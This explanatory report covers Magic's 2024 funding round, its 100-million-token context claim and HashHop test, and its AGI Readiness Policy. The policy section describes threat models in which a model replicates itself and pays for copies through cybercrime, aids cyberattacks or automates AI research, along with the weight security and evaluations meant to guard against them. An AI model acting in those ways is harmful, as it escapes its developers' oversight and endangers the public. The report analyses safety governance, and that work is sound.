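# Magic's $320 million funding round of 2024 and its AGI Readiness Policy

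## The company, the investors and the Google Cloud deal

Magic is a San Francisco company that develops AI models for writing software. On 29 August 2024 it announced $320 million of new investment and a plan to build two supercomputers on Google Cloud. It also announced a research model, LTM-2-mini, that can process 100 million tokens at once. Magic had 23 employees at the time. It had already published an AGI Readiness Policy, which sets out the dangerous capabilities it will test its models for and when it will stop developing those models.

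A token is the unit of text a language model reads and writes, usually a short word or part of a word. The context window is the number of tokens a model can take into account at once. Magic's announcement post, *100M Token Context Windows* (2024), equated 100 million tokens with about 10 million lines of code, or 750 novels. Models otherwise get their knowledge from training, mainly from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage, in which they learn to predict text. Magic bet that a model with a customer's whole codebase in its context window could work from the code itself and rely less on what it had partly memorised in training.

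### Why a coding company matters to AI safety

Magic's stated goal is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less any intellectual work a person can. The company wrote on its website, which the business news site PYMNTS quoted in August 2024, that "the most promising path to safe" AGI is to automate AI research and code generation in order to improve models and solve alignment more reliably than people could alone. Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its developers intend.

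Eric Steinberger, Magic's co-founder and chief executive, explained the reasoning in a 2024 podcast interview, Sequoia Capital's *Founder Eric Steinberger on Magic's Counterintuitive Approach to Pursuing AGI*. He argued that a model that was good enough at software engineering could do anyone's job at Magic, because the staff's work is building AI. Magic could then run copies of that model to develop its next models and work on alignment, and would no longer be limited by the supply of talented people. He gave the example of Noam Shazeer, a co-inventor of the transformer, the design behind most language models. If he had one Shazeer on his computer, he could run a million of them, and "maybe alignment would just be solved". He immediately added that he was simplifying a great deal.

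But a million copies can speed up capabilities work just as well, and Steinberger wants them to do both. For the result to be safer, alignment has to gain at least as much as capabilities do. People also have to be able to check alignment research done by systems that may not be aligned themselves. Steinberger mentioned scalable oversight, the study of how people can supervise AI systems that outperform them, and offered to devote the whole podcast to it, but he returned to his main idea without explaining how Magic would supervise such systems. Magic's policy lists automated AI research among the four dangers it covers. Investors were therefore paying Magic to pursue a capability that the company itself considers hazardous, which is why people who work on AI safety are interested in the funding of a small coding start-up.

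### The founders and the case for training their own models

Steinberger and Sebastian De Ro founded Magic in 2022. Steinberger, who was born in Vienna, took up AI at 14. While he was at school, a researcher at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, criticised his work every two weeks for a year. The resulting paper slightly improved on an algorithm by Noam Brown, a leading researcher in reinforcement learning (training by trial, error and reward). Brown then brought him in to work part time at FAIR, Facebook's AI research laboratory. Steinberger later dropped out of university and ran ClimateScience, a volunteer charity. He told Sequoia Capital that he would never have started anything else if he had known how close AGI was.

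Most start-ups that sell AI coding tools could rent a model from a larger laboratory and build a product around it, but Steinberger thinks this is a losing position. He argues that the profits of AI will be made by whoever owns the models and whoever owns the hardware, and "never at the application level". If a laboratory sees a customer making large profits from its model, it can raise the price of access, launch its own product and undercut the customer. His other reason doesn't depend on how laboratories treat their customers. Magic exists to solve the remaining research problems on the way to AGI, and he thinks a company that waits for its supplier to solve them might as well start three years later.

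Sonya Huang, who interviewed Steinberger for Sequoia, objected that plenty of companies worth $10 billion or more were built on rented cloud computing. He replied that Netflix or Airbnb is very hard to build, whereas a chat interface is not. He said that a couple of people at Magic were working on the application itself, and that the money a start-up raises in its first months would cover that work. His answer is fair for a product that is little more than an interface, but weaker for one that accumulates customers, integrations and data of its own. "Never" is also a strong prediction about a market that was then about two years old.

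He said that if training failed, the money spent on running the chips would be gone. He argued that Magic could still compete with rivals that had over $100 billion a year in revenue, because the cost of building AGI mattered more than how much a company could spend. Beyond a sufficient amount of hardware, he said, more money would not get anyone there much sooner. He believed that a sufficient amount would cost far less than $100 billion. If he was wrong, Magic would not have the money.

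### Who invested, and how much

Magic had raised three rounds before August 2024. A small seed round came first, followed by a $23 million Series A in 2023. Chris McKay, in *Magic AI Secures $117 Million to Build an AI Software Engineer*, reported a third round of $117 million in February 2024 from NFDG Ventures, the fund of the technology investors Nat Friedman and Daniel Gross, with CapitalG and the investor Elad Gil also taking part. CapitalG is the growth fund of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

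All of these backers returned for the $320 million round. The new investors were Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google; Jane Street, a trading firm; Sequoia, a venture capital firm; and Atlassian, which makes software for development teams. Magic wrote "among others" after the new names, so the public list is incomplete.

Magic did not name a lead investor, the one who normally negotiates the price and terms for the rest. McKay, in *Magic Secures $320M Funding, Partners with Google Cloud for AI Supercomputers*, wrote that Schmidt led the round. Nothing from Magic or Schmidt supports this, and it may only reflect that Magic's post lists Schmidt first. An earlier claim that Jane Street was in talks to lead also looks weak. It appeared in SiliconANGLE's *Generative AI coding assistant startup Magic AI looking to raise $200M* (2024), which was relaying a July Reuters report that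 the firm was expected to participate.

Sequoia's Huang told Steinberger in public that Magic's results on its own test of long-context recall had excited Sequoia's AI researchers, and that this "was actually what led to us investing". Steinberger confirmed that Magic had used the test in its fundraising. Sequoia therefore invested because of a research result, before there was a product to judge.

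Reports of Magic's total funding differ. McKay put it at $465 million, and PYMNTS attributed the same figure to Magic's own post, but the figure is $515 million in a copy of that post archived in March 2025. Magic must have changed the number after publication, probably before 14 January 2025, when one of its shareholders was already using the higher figure.

Wellfound's *Magic AI Funding Rounds, Valuation & Investors*, a page on a jobs site, lists rounds of $5 million, $23 million, $117 million and $320 million, which add up to the lower figure of $465 million. There is no public explanation for the other $50 million. Investors might have added money after the announcement, or Magic might have started to count earlier money that it had left out, such as loans that convert into shares. The revised post still puts the round at $320 million, so that is the safer figure for it. The company's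 own latest figure for the total, as of early 2025, is $515 million.

### The $1.5 billion valuation

Many accounts of Magic give its value as $1.5 billion. The figure comes from Reuters' *Exclusive-AI coding startup Magic seeks $1.5-billion valuation in new funding round* (2024), published on 2 July, eight weeks before the announcement. Three unnamed sources told Reuters that Magic was in talks to raise over $200 million at that valuation. This would have tripled the $500 million at which PitchBook, a financial data company, had valued Magic after the February round. The sources also said Magic had no revenue and no product for sale. Magic declined to comment.

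Neither Magic nor any named investor appears to have confirmed the $1.5 billion valuation since. The round also closed at $320 million, well above the $200 million Reuters described. If the valuation included the new money, $200 million would have bought about 13% of the company and $320 million about 21%. Founders do not usually give up that much more of a company without renegotiating the price, so the final valuation could well have been higher. For comparison, SiliconANGLE's *AI coding assistant startup Magic closes $320M round* (2024) reported that Codeium, a rival with more than 700,000 active users, raised $150 million on the same day at a valuation of $1.25 billion.

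One shareholder, Flat Capital, does publish accounts. It is a listed Swedish investment company whose founders include the chief executive of the payments firm Klarna. In *Flat invests 9 MSEK in the AI and code generating company Magic* (2025), a press release of 14 January, it announced that it had bought existing shares, so the money went to an earlier shareholder, not to Magic. Flat Capital's *Annual Report 2024* gives the exact cost as 8,530,784 kronor, under $1 million. Flat did not disclose how many shares it bought or what valuation of Magic the price implied.

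Flat Capital's *Year-end report* for 2025 does not settle the matter either. It gives only a combined value, 450.9 million kronor, for a group of fourteen holdings that includes Magic. Flat bases the values in that group on the most recent transaction within twelve months. For Magic, that might be a trade in its shares during 2025, or it might be Flat's own purchase, which Flat booked in 2024 and announced in January.

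### The machines

Magic planned two systems. Magic-G4 would use NVIDIA's H100, the standard chip for training large models in 2024. Magic-G5 would use the GB200 NVL72, a rack that links 72 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips so they can work almost as one processor. Amin Vahdat (2024) announced the partnership for Google the same day in *Magic partners with Google Cloud to train frontier-scale LLMs*. He expected the Blackwell systems to become available early in 2025 and Magic to scale up to tens of thousands of chips. Steinberger said in the same announcement that Magic's goal was to build AGI, "and that will take a lot of compute".

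Vahdat put the performance of the two machines at 160 exaflops, or 160 billion billion operations a second. SiliconANGLE compared this with Aurora, a US government supercomputer that had reached 10.6 exaflops in a test that May. The comparison overstates Magic's advantage, because Aurora's figure was measured on a working machine, while Google's described machines that did not yet exist at full size. Google also did not state the numerical precision behind its figure, and a chip's nominal speed is several times higher when it calculates with shorter, less exact numbers.

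Magic described itself in the post as 23 people and 8,000 H100s, or about 350 chips per employee. It did not specify whether these chips were Magic-G4 or an older cluster. Either is possible, because Magic wrote both that it was already training a larger model on a "new supercomputer" and that it was building its "next two".

Alphabet owned part of Magic through CapitalG and was its preferred supplier of computing through Google Cloud, so some of the money Magic raised from all its investors would return to Alphabet as revenue. This isn't improper, but it makes the investment weaker evidence of confidence in Magic's research, because a shareholder that is also a supplier can profit even if the research fails. Steinberger's argument against renting a model from a laboratory that could become a competitor also applies here, since Magic rents its hardware from a company that trains and sells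 competing models. He also says hardware is one of the two places where the profits will end up.

### Terms that nobody has published

The announcements are good evidence of who invested and what Magic intended to build, since Magic, Google and NVIDIA all put their names to them, but they contain almost nothing about the contracts. Magic has not disclosed what share of the company the investors received, whether any of them took a board seat, or which decisions they can block. Neither Magic nor Google said whether Magic is a public-benefit corporation, whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

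An investor could have made its money conditional on Magic keeping to its safety policy, or asked for a say in any change to it, but Magic announced no such terms. In the post, Magic wrote that advanced AI calls for "the same sensitivity as the nuclear industry", referred to its existing commitments on safety testing, and advertised for a head of security who would also push for stricter regulation. Magic made these promises unilaterally and can revise them the same way. Small shareholders are unlikely to hold it to them. Flat Capital wrote in its annual report that, as a mostly passive minority owner, it has limited opportunity to influence how its companies handle even the sustainability questions it screens for.

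It is also not public how much of the $320 million was for computing, because Google gave no contract price and Magic has published no accounts. A rough calculation suggests that the share was large. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, running 8,000 H100s all year would cost about $140 million, more than two-fifths of the round, excluding any Blackwell chips. It is uncertain how many Blackwell chips Magic obtained. Magic's post *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (September 2026) quotes training costs on GB200 chips and says that the company did not have 100,000 chips "yet", which is consistent with Magic having either the tens of thousands it had planned or far fewer.

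## Tests of the 100-million-token claim

Magic needed thousands of chips to train its models, but it claimed that LTM-2-mini, once trained, could hold a 100-million-token context in a small fraction of the memory of one H100. A standard transformer would need hundreds of H100s for the same context.

### What a long context costs

A transformer writes one token at a time, using a mechanism called attention to draw on the whole context. For every past token, it stores a key and a value, both lists of numbers, in the KV cache. To produce a new token, the model compares a query, another list of numbers, with every key and draws most on the values whose keys match best. The cache grows in proportion to the length of the text, and so does the computation for each new token.

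Magic worked out the cost for Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest openly available model in August 2024. It has 126 layers, and each layer keeps 8 sets of keys and values for every token. Each key or value is 128 numbers long, and each number takes 2 bytes. Doubling the result, because there is a value for every key, gives the memory for one token:

126 × 8 × 128 × 2 bytes × 2 = 516,096 bytes

Each token, roughly a short word, takes up about half a megabyte of memory, so 100 million tokens require 51.6 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a single user would need about 645 of them. Magic's figure is 638 because it rounded the total down to 51 terabytes before dividing.

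The computation grows just as fast. By Magic's formula, attention over 100 million tokens would take Llama about 413 trillion operations for every token it wrote. The rest of the model needs roughly 0.8 trillion, by the usual estimate of two operations per parameter (the adjustable numbers in a model). Magic said its own mechanism needs roughly one-thousandth of the computation of Llama's attention, which would be less than the rest of the model needs.

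The factor of 1,000 covers attention only, and it compares a model Magic called "mini" with one of the largest transformers of the day. Small transformers also need less computation for attention. Magic expected its largest LTM-2 model to need about twice as much computation for the context as the mini model, which would still be one five-hundredth of Llama's.

A smaller model wouldn't explain the memory claim, though. Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model in the same family, would still need about 13 terabytes of memory for 100 million tokens, which is the capacity of 164 H100s. If the claim is true, Magic must have replaced standard attention or changed it drastically. Magic called its method a "sequence-dimension algorithm" and has not published how it works.

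The claim is physically possible. At three characters per token, the ratio in Magic's test code, 100 million tokens of plain text take up 300 megabytes. One H100 could hold more than 200 copies of that text, but it is hard to store it in a form that a model can search quickly and reason with.

### How HashHop works

Magic's evidence for the claim was HashHop, a test it wrote because it thought the usual one, needle in a haystack, was too easy. In the usual test, the tester hides a stray fact in a long text and asks the model to find it. Magic's example was a sentence about two people having coffee at Blue Bottle, hidden in a novel about whales. The sentence is so out of place that a model can learn to spot oddities and discard nearly everything else. Designs that compress the whole text into a small, fixed-size memory can therefore score well even though they cannot retain all of it.

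HashHop removes the oddity by making everything equally meaningless. The context consists of pairs of random strings, called hashes, in shuffled order. A tiny version might look like this:

    hWm → cVd
    bRk → xLp
    qTz → hWm
    cVd → uAe
    nJs → fGy

The tester gives the model a starting hash, such as qTz, and asks it to follow the chain for three hops. The model has to find the pair that starts with qTz, which leads to hWm, then the pair that starts with hWm, which leads to cVd, and then the pair that starts with cVd, which leads to uAe. The other two pairs are distractors. Because the strings are random, the model can't predict a link or compress the list, and it can't tell in advance which pairs it will need. The example code in Magic's *HashHop Long Context Evaluation* (2024) uses 16-character hashes. At that length, a 100-million-token context would hold roughly eight million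 pairs.

Magic took the idea of several hops from RULER, an earlier benchmark. It justified the idea by noting that in software, one variable takes its value from another, which may come from a library imported elsewhere in the program.

The model can answer by writing out every hash along the way, so that each step is one lookup, or it can go straight from qTz to uAe. Going straight to uAe is harder because the model has to make all the jumps internally before it writes anything. *Planning vs Reasoning* (2024), which used HashHop to study how models plan ahead, pointed out that a model cannot memorise the answers because a program generates new hashes for every test. The paper also called the benchmark relatively artificial for its use of hashes.

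### The recall results

Magic trained its LTM architecture on hashes and reported these scores:

| Context length | One to six hops, with steps written out | Two hops, answer only |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 to 32 million tokens | 100% | 100% |
| 50 million tokens | 95% | 95% |
| 100 million tokens | 85% to 95%, depending on the number of hops | 80% |

The figures are impressive if they are right. Recall was perfect at 16 times the 2 million tokens that Google's Gemini models could take at the time, and fell off only near the 100-million-token limit. The Decoder's *LTM-2-mini sets new record for AI context processing* gives the Gemini figure.

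The differences between scores at 100 million tokens probably mean little. Recall did not decline steadily as the number of hops rose, and every score is a multiple of five. Magic did not report how many questions it asked. If it asked twenty at each setting, the gap between 85% and 95% is only two questions. Magic also wrote, without giving numbers, that performance got worse at three or more hops when the model had to skip the intermediate steps. It blamed the settings it had chosen for that model.

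A more serious limitation is that the model had trained on the same kind of data as the test. This is a reasonable way to test whether a design can store and find millions of arbitrary facts, and Magic described hashes as "toy tasks" that helped its architecture research. But a model trained only on hashes never has to learn English or Python, and one that does might use its memory quite differently. Magic published no recall scores for LTM-2-mini on ordinary text or code. It released the program that generates HashHop problems but not the model, so outsiders could run the test only on other systems.

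### The two coding demonstrations

The post also showed two pieces of working software, which Magic said had been produced by a separate prototype, not LTM-2-mini. The prototype used the same long-context mechanism but was trained on written requests paired with the code changes that satisfied them. It was several orders of magnitude smaller than the leading models of 2024. Magic admitted that the prototype was not yet good enough at coding and that it produced "the occasional reasonable output".

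In one demonstration, the prototype built a calculator with a custom framework for graphical interfaces. It had to learn the framework's rules from the context, which is the ability Magic was relying on. In a well-known framework the task would have been trivial, because models are trained on thousands of examples. In the other demonstration, the prototype added a password-strength meter to Documenso, an open-source program for signing documents, without human help. Magic conceded that the feature was common and that the instructions were more specific than a developer would usually get.

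Both demonstrations are selected successes, and Magic did not give a success rate or say how many tokens of context either task involved. The demonstrations suggest that a small model with Magic's mechanism could learn something from unfamiliar code, but they are not evidence that it could do so across 100 million tokens.

### A reconstruction from outside

In January 2026 Asankhaya Sharma published *Reverse Engineering a $500M Mystery* on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He tried to work out what Magic had done, starting from the way models split text into tokens. An ordinary model splits a 16-character hash into about seven tokens, so it has to learn that one sequence of tokens leads to another. Sharma made each hash a single token, which reduces every hop to looking up one item in a list.

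Sharma's program gives each token a random list of 128 numbers. Two lists almost never resemble each other, so when the program compares the starting hash with every key in the context, only the correct key matches strongly. It reads the corresponding value and repeats the process for the next hop. The program is about 300 lines long and involves no training. It scored 100% at every length he tried, up to 10 million tokens. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, fell from 96% at 10,000 tokens to 4% at a million, but nobody had prepared it for hashes or given it tokens so well suited to the task.

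Sharma then built a system that could write code. A model with 165 million parameters found relevant functions and passed them as text to a separate model with 1.5 billion parameters, which wrote the code. The combined system, with about 1.7 billion parameters, produced a calculator in an invented framework and a password-strength meter. The tasks were similar to Magic's, but Sharma wrote his own framework, and his meter went into a mock document-signing application, whereas Magic's prototype had edited the real Documenso code.

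The reconstruction shows that a high score on HashHop requires no understanding of code. The task doesn't even need a neural network, since a programmer could solve it in a few lines with a dictionary, the standard data structure for lookups. HashHop is difficult only for a model that has to do the lookup inside its own architecture. Sharma's code-finding model also shows a wide gap between lookup and useful work. It found the right function every time among 2,000, but only 70% of the time among 20,000, even when the request contained the function's exact name. A commenter suggested that grep, a decades-old text search tool, might do better, and Sharma largely agreed.

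Sharma's program is much weaker evidence about Magic's model. It compares each query with every key, which is the computation Magic claimed to have cut a thousandfold, so it neither reproduces nor refutes the efficiency claim. Sharma acknowledged that he could not know whether Magic's system resembled his. He also suggested that Magic's real innovation was probably its retrieval mechanism, but this is a guess.

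Perfect recall may also be the wrong target. Researchers who developed TTT-E2E, a published method in which a model keeps training on a text as it reads, argued on NVIDIA's developer blog that people improve with experience despite imperfect recall of details. For example, a student may forget the first word of a lecture but keep the intuition. A model that worked this way would do badly on HashHop, where every detail matters equally, but might still be good at programming.

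### Long context against search and tools

The leading models of late 2026 have context windows of about a million tokens, about a hundredth of the 100 million Magic claimed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the specification for the model it released in September, lists a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. The model's November successor has the same limits, according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* puts the window of Anthropic's newest public model at a million tokens. Google's Gemini 4 Argon has a limit of about a million tokens for its input, reasoning and answer combined, as Yang Liang (2026) reported for the Chinese technology site DoNews. These windows are shorter than the 2 million tokens Gemini offered in 2024.

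Models did get better at using the context windows they have. OpenAI tests this by hiding eight near-identical requests in a long conversation and asking for the reply to a particular one, so the model can't find the right request just because it stands out. On contexts between 512,000 and a million tokens, OpenAI reported a score of 96.3% for GPT-6 Astra, up from 73.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

GraphWalks, a test in which models follow links between nodes in a long list, is closer to HashHop. Agentpedia, a site about AI coding tools, reported Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos 5. At a million tokens, the model scored 97.5 out of 100 at finding the nodes that link directly to a given one, but 79.4 at tracing links outward step by step. Magic's 100% at the same length is higher, but it came from a model trained on hashes, while Mythos 5 is a general-purpose model.

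Price is one reason context windows have stayed near a million tokens. TrustList gives GPT-6.2 Astra's rate as $8 per million input tokens, doubling for the whole request once it passes 272,000 tokens. At the doubled rate, reading 100 million tokens once would cost $1,600. Magic's mechanism, if it works as described, would be valuable because it would lower that cost.

The other reason is that models can now do more without a long context. In the comments on his article, Sharma suggested that Magic had gone quiet because tool use and reasoning had made long context less relevant. He had no inside knowledge of Magic, but developments since 2024 mostly support his view that long context has become less relevant. A coding agent does not need a whole codebase in its context if it can search the files, open the ones it needs and search again. Such an agent could solve the miniature HashHop problem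 above with three text searches, however long the list was.

Yang also reported that Gemini 4 Argon had helped Google's Chrome team restructure tens of millions of lines of code in weeks instead of months. By Magic's conversion, a million-token window holds about 100,000 lines, and LTM-2-mini's 100-million-token window would hold about 10 million. The Chrome project would therefore have needed some form of search with either model.

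Agents can also keep working when their context window fills up. Earlier agents summarised their work so far and could lose details, such as why a particular fix had failed. GPT-6 Astra can keep running notes and search its earlier context windows in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Anthropic wrote that its Fable 5 model stays focused across millions of tokens on long tasks and improves its results by using its own notes.

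An agent that relies on search has to suspect that something exists before it will look for it. If a change breaks an assumption in a distant file that shares no names with the code being edited, the agent may never open that file. A model with all the code in its context might notice the problem, but that depends on its ability to reason over the whole context, which HashHop does not measure. Without access to an LTM model, nobody outside Magic can compare the two approaches on real code.

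Magic has continued to pursue long context. In September 2026 it described its long-context work as "now quite mature" and said that this work, together with pretraining and reinforcement learning on agent tasks, was sufficient for building superhuman coding agents. It gave no new recall scores and still did not explain the method. It next plans to train agents that keep learning after deployment through their long contexts. Search seems a less complete substitute for long context in such agents, because an agent can look up a fact it once wrote down more easily than everything it learned from months on a project.

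## What the AGI Readiness Policy commits Magic to

A coding agent that keeps learning for months could help someone break into computer systems or speed up the development of more dangerous AI. Magic wrote its AGI Readiness Policy to deal with such capabilities as they appear. The policy dates from the spring or summer of 2024. It relies on LiveCodeBench, a coding test released in March of that year, and Magic's funding announcement on 29 August already referred to its safety commitments.

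Magic joined the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in February 2025, along with NVIDIA and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). Sixteen other companies had signed the commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promise to publish a safety framework that explains how they assess risks and when they would not deploy a model. The commitments are voluntary, and Magic had published its framework before it joined.

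### From a coding score to a halt

The policy's main passages appear in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares the policies of twelve companies. A frontier safety policy is a developer's published plan for testing its models for severe risks and reducing those risks. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, introduced the idea in 2023.

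Under the policy, Magic's engineers score its models on public and private coding benchmarks, possibly with help from outside advisers. The public benchmark is LiveCodeBench, a set of programming contest problems. The model writes a program for each problem, and its score is the share of programs that pass the tests. Each problem is dated so that testers can leave out any that a model might have seen in training, which makes a score hard to interpret without the period it covers.

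If a model scores above 50% at the end of a training run, Magic must add "a full system of dangerous capabilities evaluations and planned mitigations" to the policy before it does substantial further development or releases such a model to the public. The evaluations would test whether a model could help cause serious harm, and the mitigations are the steps Magic would take to reduce that risk. If Magic does not have adequate evaluations when a model passes the threshold, it will halt further development until they are ready.

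Magic would stop development if it lacked tests for dangerous capabilities, whether or not the model was dangerous. If the tests showed that a model had crossed one of the policy's red lines, Magic would adopt safety measures. In the worst case, these would include delaying or pausing development until it had mitigated or contained the dangerous capability.

The promise to stop development if tests are missing is firmer because it isn't qualified by "worst case". But Magic decides which evaluations are adequate and how much further development counts as substantial. A company could avoid a long halt by writing a minimal set of evaluations.

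### The four red lines

The AGI Readiness Policy covers four threat models, or ways a model could contribute to a catastrophe. For each, it describes a level of capability that would require strong mitigations, and it calls these levels illustrative.

A model would cross the cyberoffense threshold if it made finding unknown software flaws or breaking critical infrastructure at least ten times cheaper for a malicious expert. Access to a major government's classified information would also count, as would giving a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing a substantial chance of breaking critical infrastructure.

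The threshold for automated AI research is a model that can effectively replace high-level machine learning researchers, or that dramatically speeds up the growth of effective compute, a measure that treats better algorithms as extra hardware. The threshold for autonomous replication is a model that could keep itself running through cybercrime and pay for any number of copies, if someone gave it its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and told it to do so. The biological threshold is a model that would let a non-expert make a viable pandemic agent, or an expert create a new biological threat. Magic was less sure that the biological danger applied to its models, and listed it as a potential concern.

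Only the cyberoffense threshold contains numbers, but Magic does not specify what "ten times cheaper" is relative to. The threshold is fixed if the comparison is with an attacker who has no AI, but if the attacker can already use other companies' models, it becomes harder to reach every time those models improve. OpenAI avoided this problem in its threshold for biological and chemical weapons by measuring a model's help against the tools available in 2021.

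### Security, safeguards and oversight

Magic acknowledged that refusals and monitoring work only while it controls the model, since a thief could run a stolen copy without them, and it put particular emphasis on security. It promised to limit access within the company and to make its weights extremely hard to steal, at first for criminals and other non-state groups and eventually for governments. It based these measures on a report by RAND, an American research institute, about protecting model weights.

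RAND defined security levels by the attackers each should stop. Google DeepMind matches those levels to particular capabilities, but Magic's promise, as METR reproduces it, has no such levels. The timing is also a problem because Magic will introduce the measures "if and when" it sees evidence that its models are proficient at the covered threats. By then, someone may already have copied the model.

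If the evaluations find a dangerous capability, Magic must also add safeguards before it makes the model widely available. For example, it will train models to refuse harmful requests, and it may use automatic classifiers to check their outputs for misuse, possibly including misuse by its own staff. Magic expected to need other kinds of safeguards and promised to publish the full set by the time it finished implementing the policy.

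Engineers who find that a model has passed a threshold must tell Magic's leadership and board of directors immediately. Magic also promised to appoint someone to report to the board every quarter on the policy's progress and the models' benchmark scores. This is sensible for a small firm, but the information stays within the company, and the engineers who build the models also score them.

The board can also change the benchmarks or raise the threshold, with input from external security and AI safety advisers. The reason Magic gives for raising it is public evidence that more capable models could spread freely without a significant risk of catastrophe. Since February 2025, Magic has also been committed to explaining changes in its approach publicly, as a signatory of the Seoul commitments. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in AGORA's archive of AI laws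 and policies, includes this undertaking.

### How the policy compares with others

METR looked for nine elements in the twelve policies, as they stood in December 2025:

| Element | Policies that contain it | Magic |
|---|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Yes |
| Security for model weights | 11 | Yes |
| Deployment mitigations | 12 | Yes |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | No |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Yes |
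| Eliciting a model's full capabilities | 7 | No |
| Timing and frequency of evaluations | 9 | Yes |
| Accountability | 12 | Yes |
| Provisions for updating the policy | 12 | Yes |

Magic has seven of the nine, which puts it eighth of the twelve companies. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft have all nine, and Amazon has eight.

Magic and NVIDIA are the only companies that METR lists with conditions for halting development but none for halting deployment. This is odd in Magic's case, because Magic promised to test any model that exceeds "the current frontier of coding performance" for dangerous capabilities, and to ensure sufficient protection, before deploying it publicly. If the tests find such a capability, Magic also requires mitigations before wide release. Taken literally, these promises rule out releasing a dangerous model without safeguards.

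METR was looking for commitments to stop deploying a model if dangerous capabilities appear before adequate mitigations do. Magic does not explicitly say it would withhold a model, which may be why METR left it off the list. But METR included Naver, a South Korean internet company, which wrote that it should deploy AI systems only if their safeguards have proven effective. Magic's requirement has much the same form, so the table probably understates its policy on this point.

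Magic's promises still leave gaps. A release to a few customers might not count as wide use, and Magic did not promise to withdraw a model that turns out to be dangerous after release. The promise to test before deployment also depends on the current frontier, which moves whenever a competitor releases a better model. A model that would have needed testing one year might not need it under this promise the next, though the 50% trigger would still apply. Magic later signed the Seoul commitments, which address some of these gaps. According to the law firm Freshfields, signatories pledged not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds.

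The policy also leaves out elicitation, the effort to find out the most a model can do. A model that refuses a harmful request in a test might comply after someone retrains it or finds the right prompt, and a model with good tools can do things it can't do alone. Without elicitation, Magic's future evaluations could make a model look safer than it is. The trigger has the same weakness, because Magic checks the score at the end of a training run, and more fine-tuning or time to reason could later push a model from 45% to well over 50%.

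A more demanding assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored the same twelve companies on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Magic got 11%, the third-lowest score. The median was 18%, and the highest score, Anthropic's, was only 34%.

| Area | Magic | Median |
|---|---|---|
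| Identifying risks | 12% | 16% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 14% | 17% |
| Treating risks | 8% | 21% |
| Governance | 10% | 20% |

Stelling and colleagues praised Magic's numerical indicators and its plan to consult outside experts on its evaluations and on changes to its benchmarks. They criticised Magic for lacking an internal audit, strong arrangements for staff to raise concerns, and a commitment to share information with governments or other companies. They also credited Magic with quarterly evaluations, which seems generous, because the quarterly scores Magic promised its board come from coding benchmarks, not tests for dangerous capabilities.

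METR's count is more favorable to Magic because it records only whether an element is present, while Stelling and colleagues graded how fully a company described it. Magic's policy has most of the usual parts, but many are only one or two sentences long. Neither assessment measured what Magic does in practice, so a company with good practices and a short policy would score poorly on both.

Some of the other policies have also changed since the assessments. Both assessments used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, but METR's *Published company policies* lists version 3.4. Stelling and colleagues noted that Anthropic moved away from promises to pause unilaterally when it released version 3 in February 2026. Magic's promise to halt if evaluations are missing does not depend on what its competitors do, so on this point its low-scoring policy is stricter on paper than the successor to Anthropic's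 top-scoring one.

### Whether a coding score is a good trigger

Proper evaluations are expensive. Testing for biological risk can mean hiring biologists to write and mark questions, or running trials that compare novices with and without the model. If Magic's models were far behind those already publicly available, they would add little danger, and the money would be better spent later. METR has drafted an example policy for developers in this position, under which they run cheap tests until a model passes a threshold of general capability, then thorough ones.

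A number is also less open to dispute than the wording most companies use. Stelling and colleagues found that most of the twelve defined their thresholds in terms such as "meaningful uplift" without explaining how much help would count as meaningful. Anyone with access to a Magic model could check whether it scored above 50% on LiveCodeBench. But Magic has never released LTM-2-mini, and the provisions METR reproduces don't require it to publish its scores, so only Magic can check until it releases a model or its results.

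The score is also an indirect sign of danger. Programming skill is plausibly related to cyberoffense and AI research, which both involve writing a lot of code, but its connection with biological weapons is much weaker. A model could know a great deal about pathogens and still be a mediocre programmer, although a company that trains its models mainly for coding is less likely to build such a model.

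LiveCodeBench's contest problems are short and self-contained, so they barely test a model's ability to work with a very long context, which Magic was trying to improve. A model that was only average at contest problems but could reason over ten million lines of code at once might be unusually good at finding security flaws that depend on several distant parts of a program, and still score below 50%. The policy's private benchmarks might detect this ability if they test long contexts.

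The 50% threshold will also become outdated. Magic set it for a company approaching the frontier of 2024, and leading models have since gone far beyond it. A new model that scores 55% adds much less danger now than it would have then, so Magic would have a reasonable case for raising the threshold. An advantage of keeping it fixed is that competitors' releases cannot weaken it the way they weaken a promise tied to the current frontier.

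The deferred detail worries me less for a company with weak models than for one that is about to pass the threshold.

Magic would have to write its evaluations and mitigations when it had a promising new model and investors waiting for a product. At the rent assumed earlier, leaving its H100s idle would cost about $384,000 a day. That cost gives Magic a good reason to prepare the evaluations early, but also a reason to accept weak ones if it hasn't done so.

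### Automated research as goal and threat

Steinberger wants a model that could do anyone's job at Magic. Such a model could replace high-level machine learning researchers, so building it would cross the policy's red line for automated AI research.

Magic can work toward a capability it considers hazardous without necessarily contradicting itself, just as laboratories can study dangerous viruses. The policy requires precautions at the red line but doesn't forbid Magic to reach it. Magic responds to the danger by arguing that automated researchers could solve alignment more reliably than people.

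The policy's safeguards are poorly suited to the threat from automated AI research. Refusals and output monitoring are mainly meant to stop customers from misusing a model, and Magic can hardly train its model to refuse research that it wants the model to do. The conditions on public release don't help either, because Magic would run its automated researchers inside the company. Google DeepMind requires a review before large-scale internal use of a model that reaches its thresholds for AI research, and OpenAI's policy covers significant agents that only its own staff use. Magic's policy does offer better security against theft of the model and a possible pause in the worst case.

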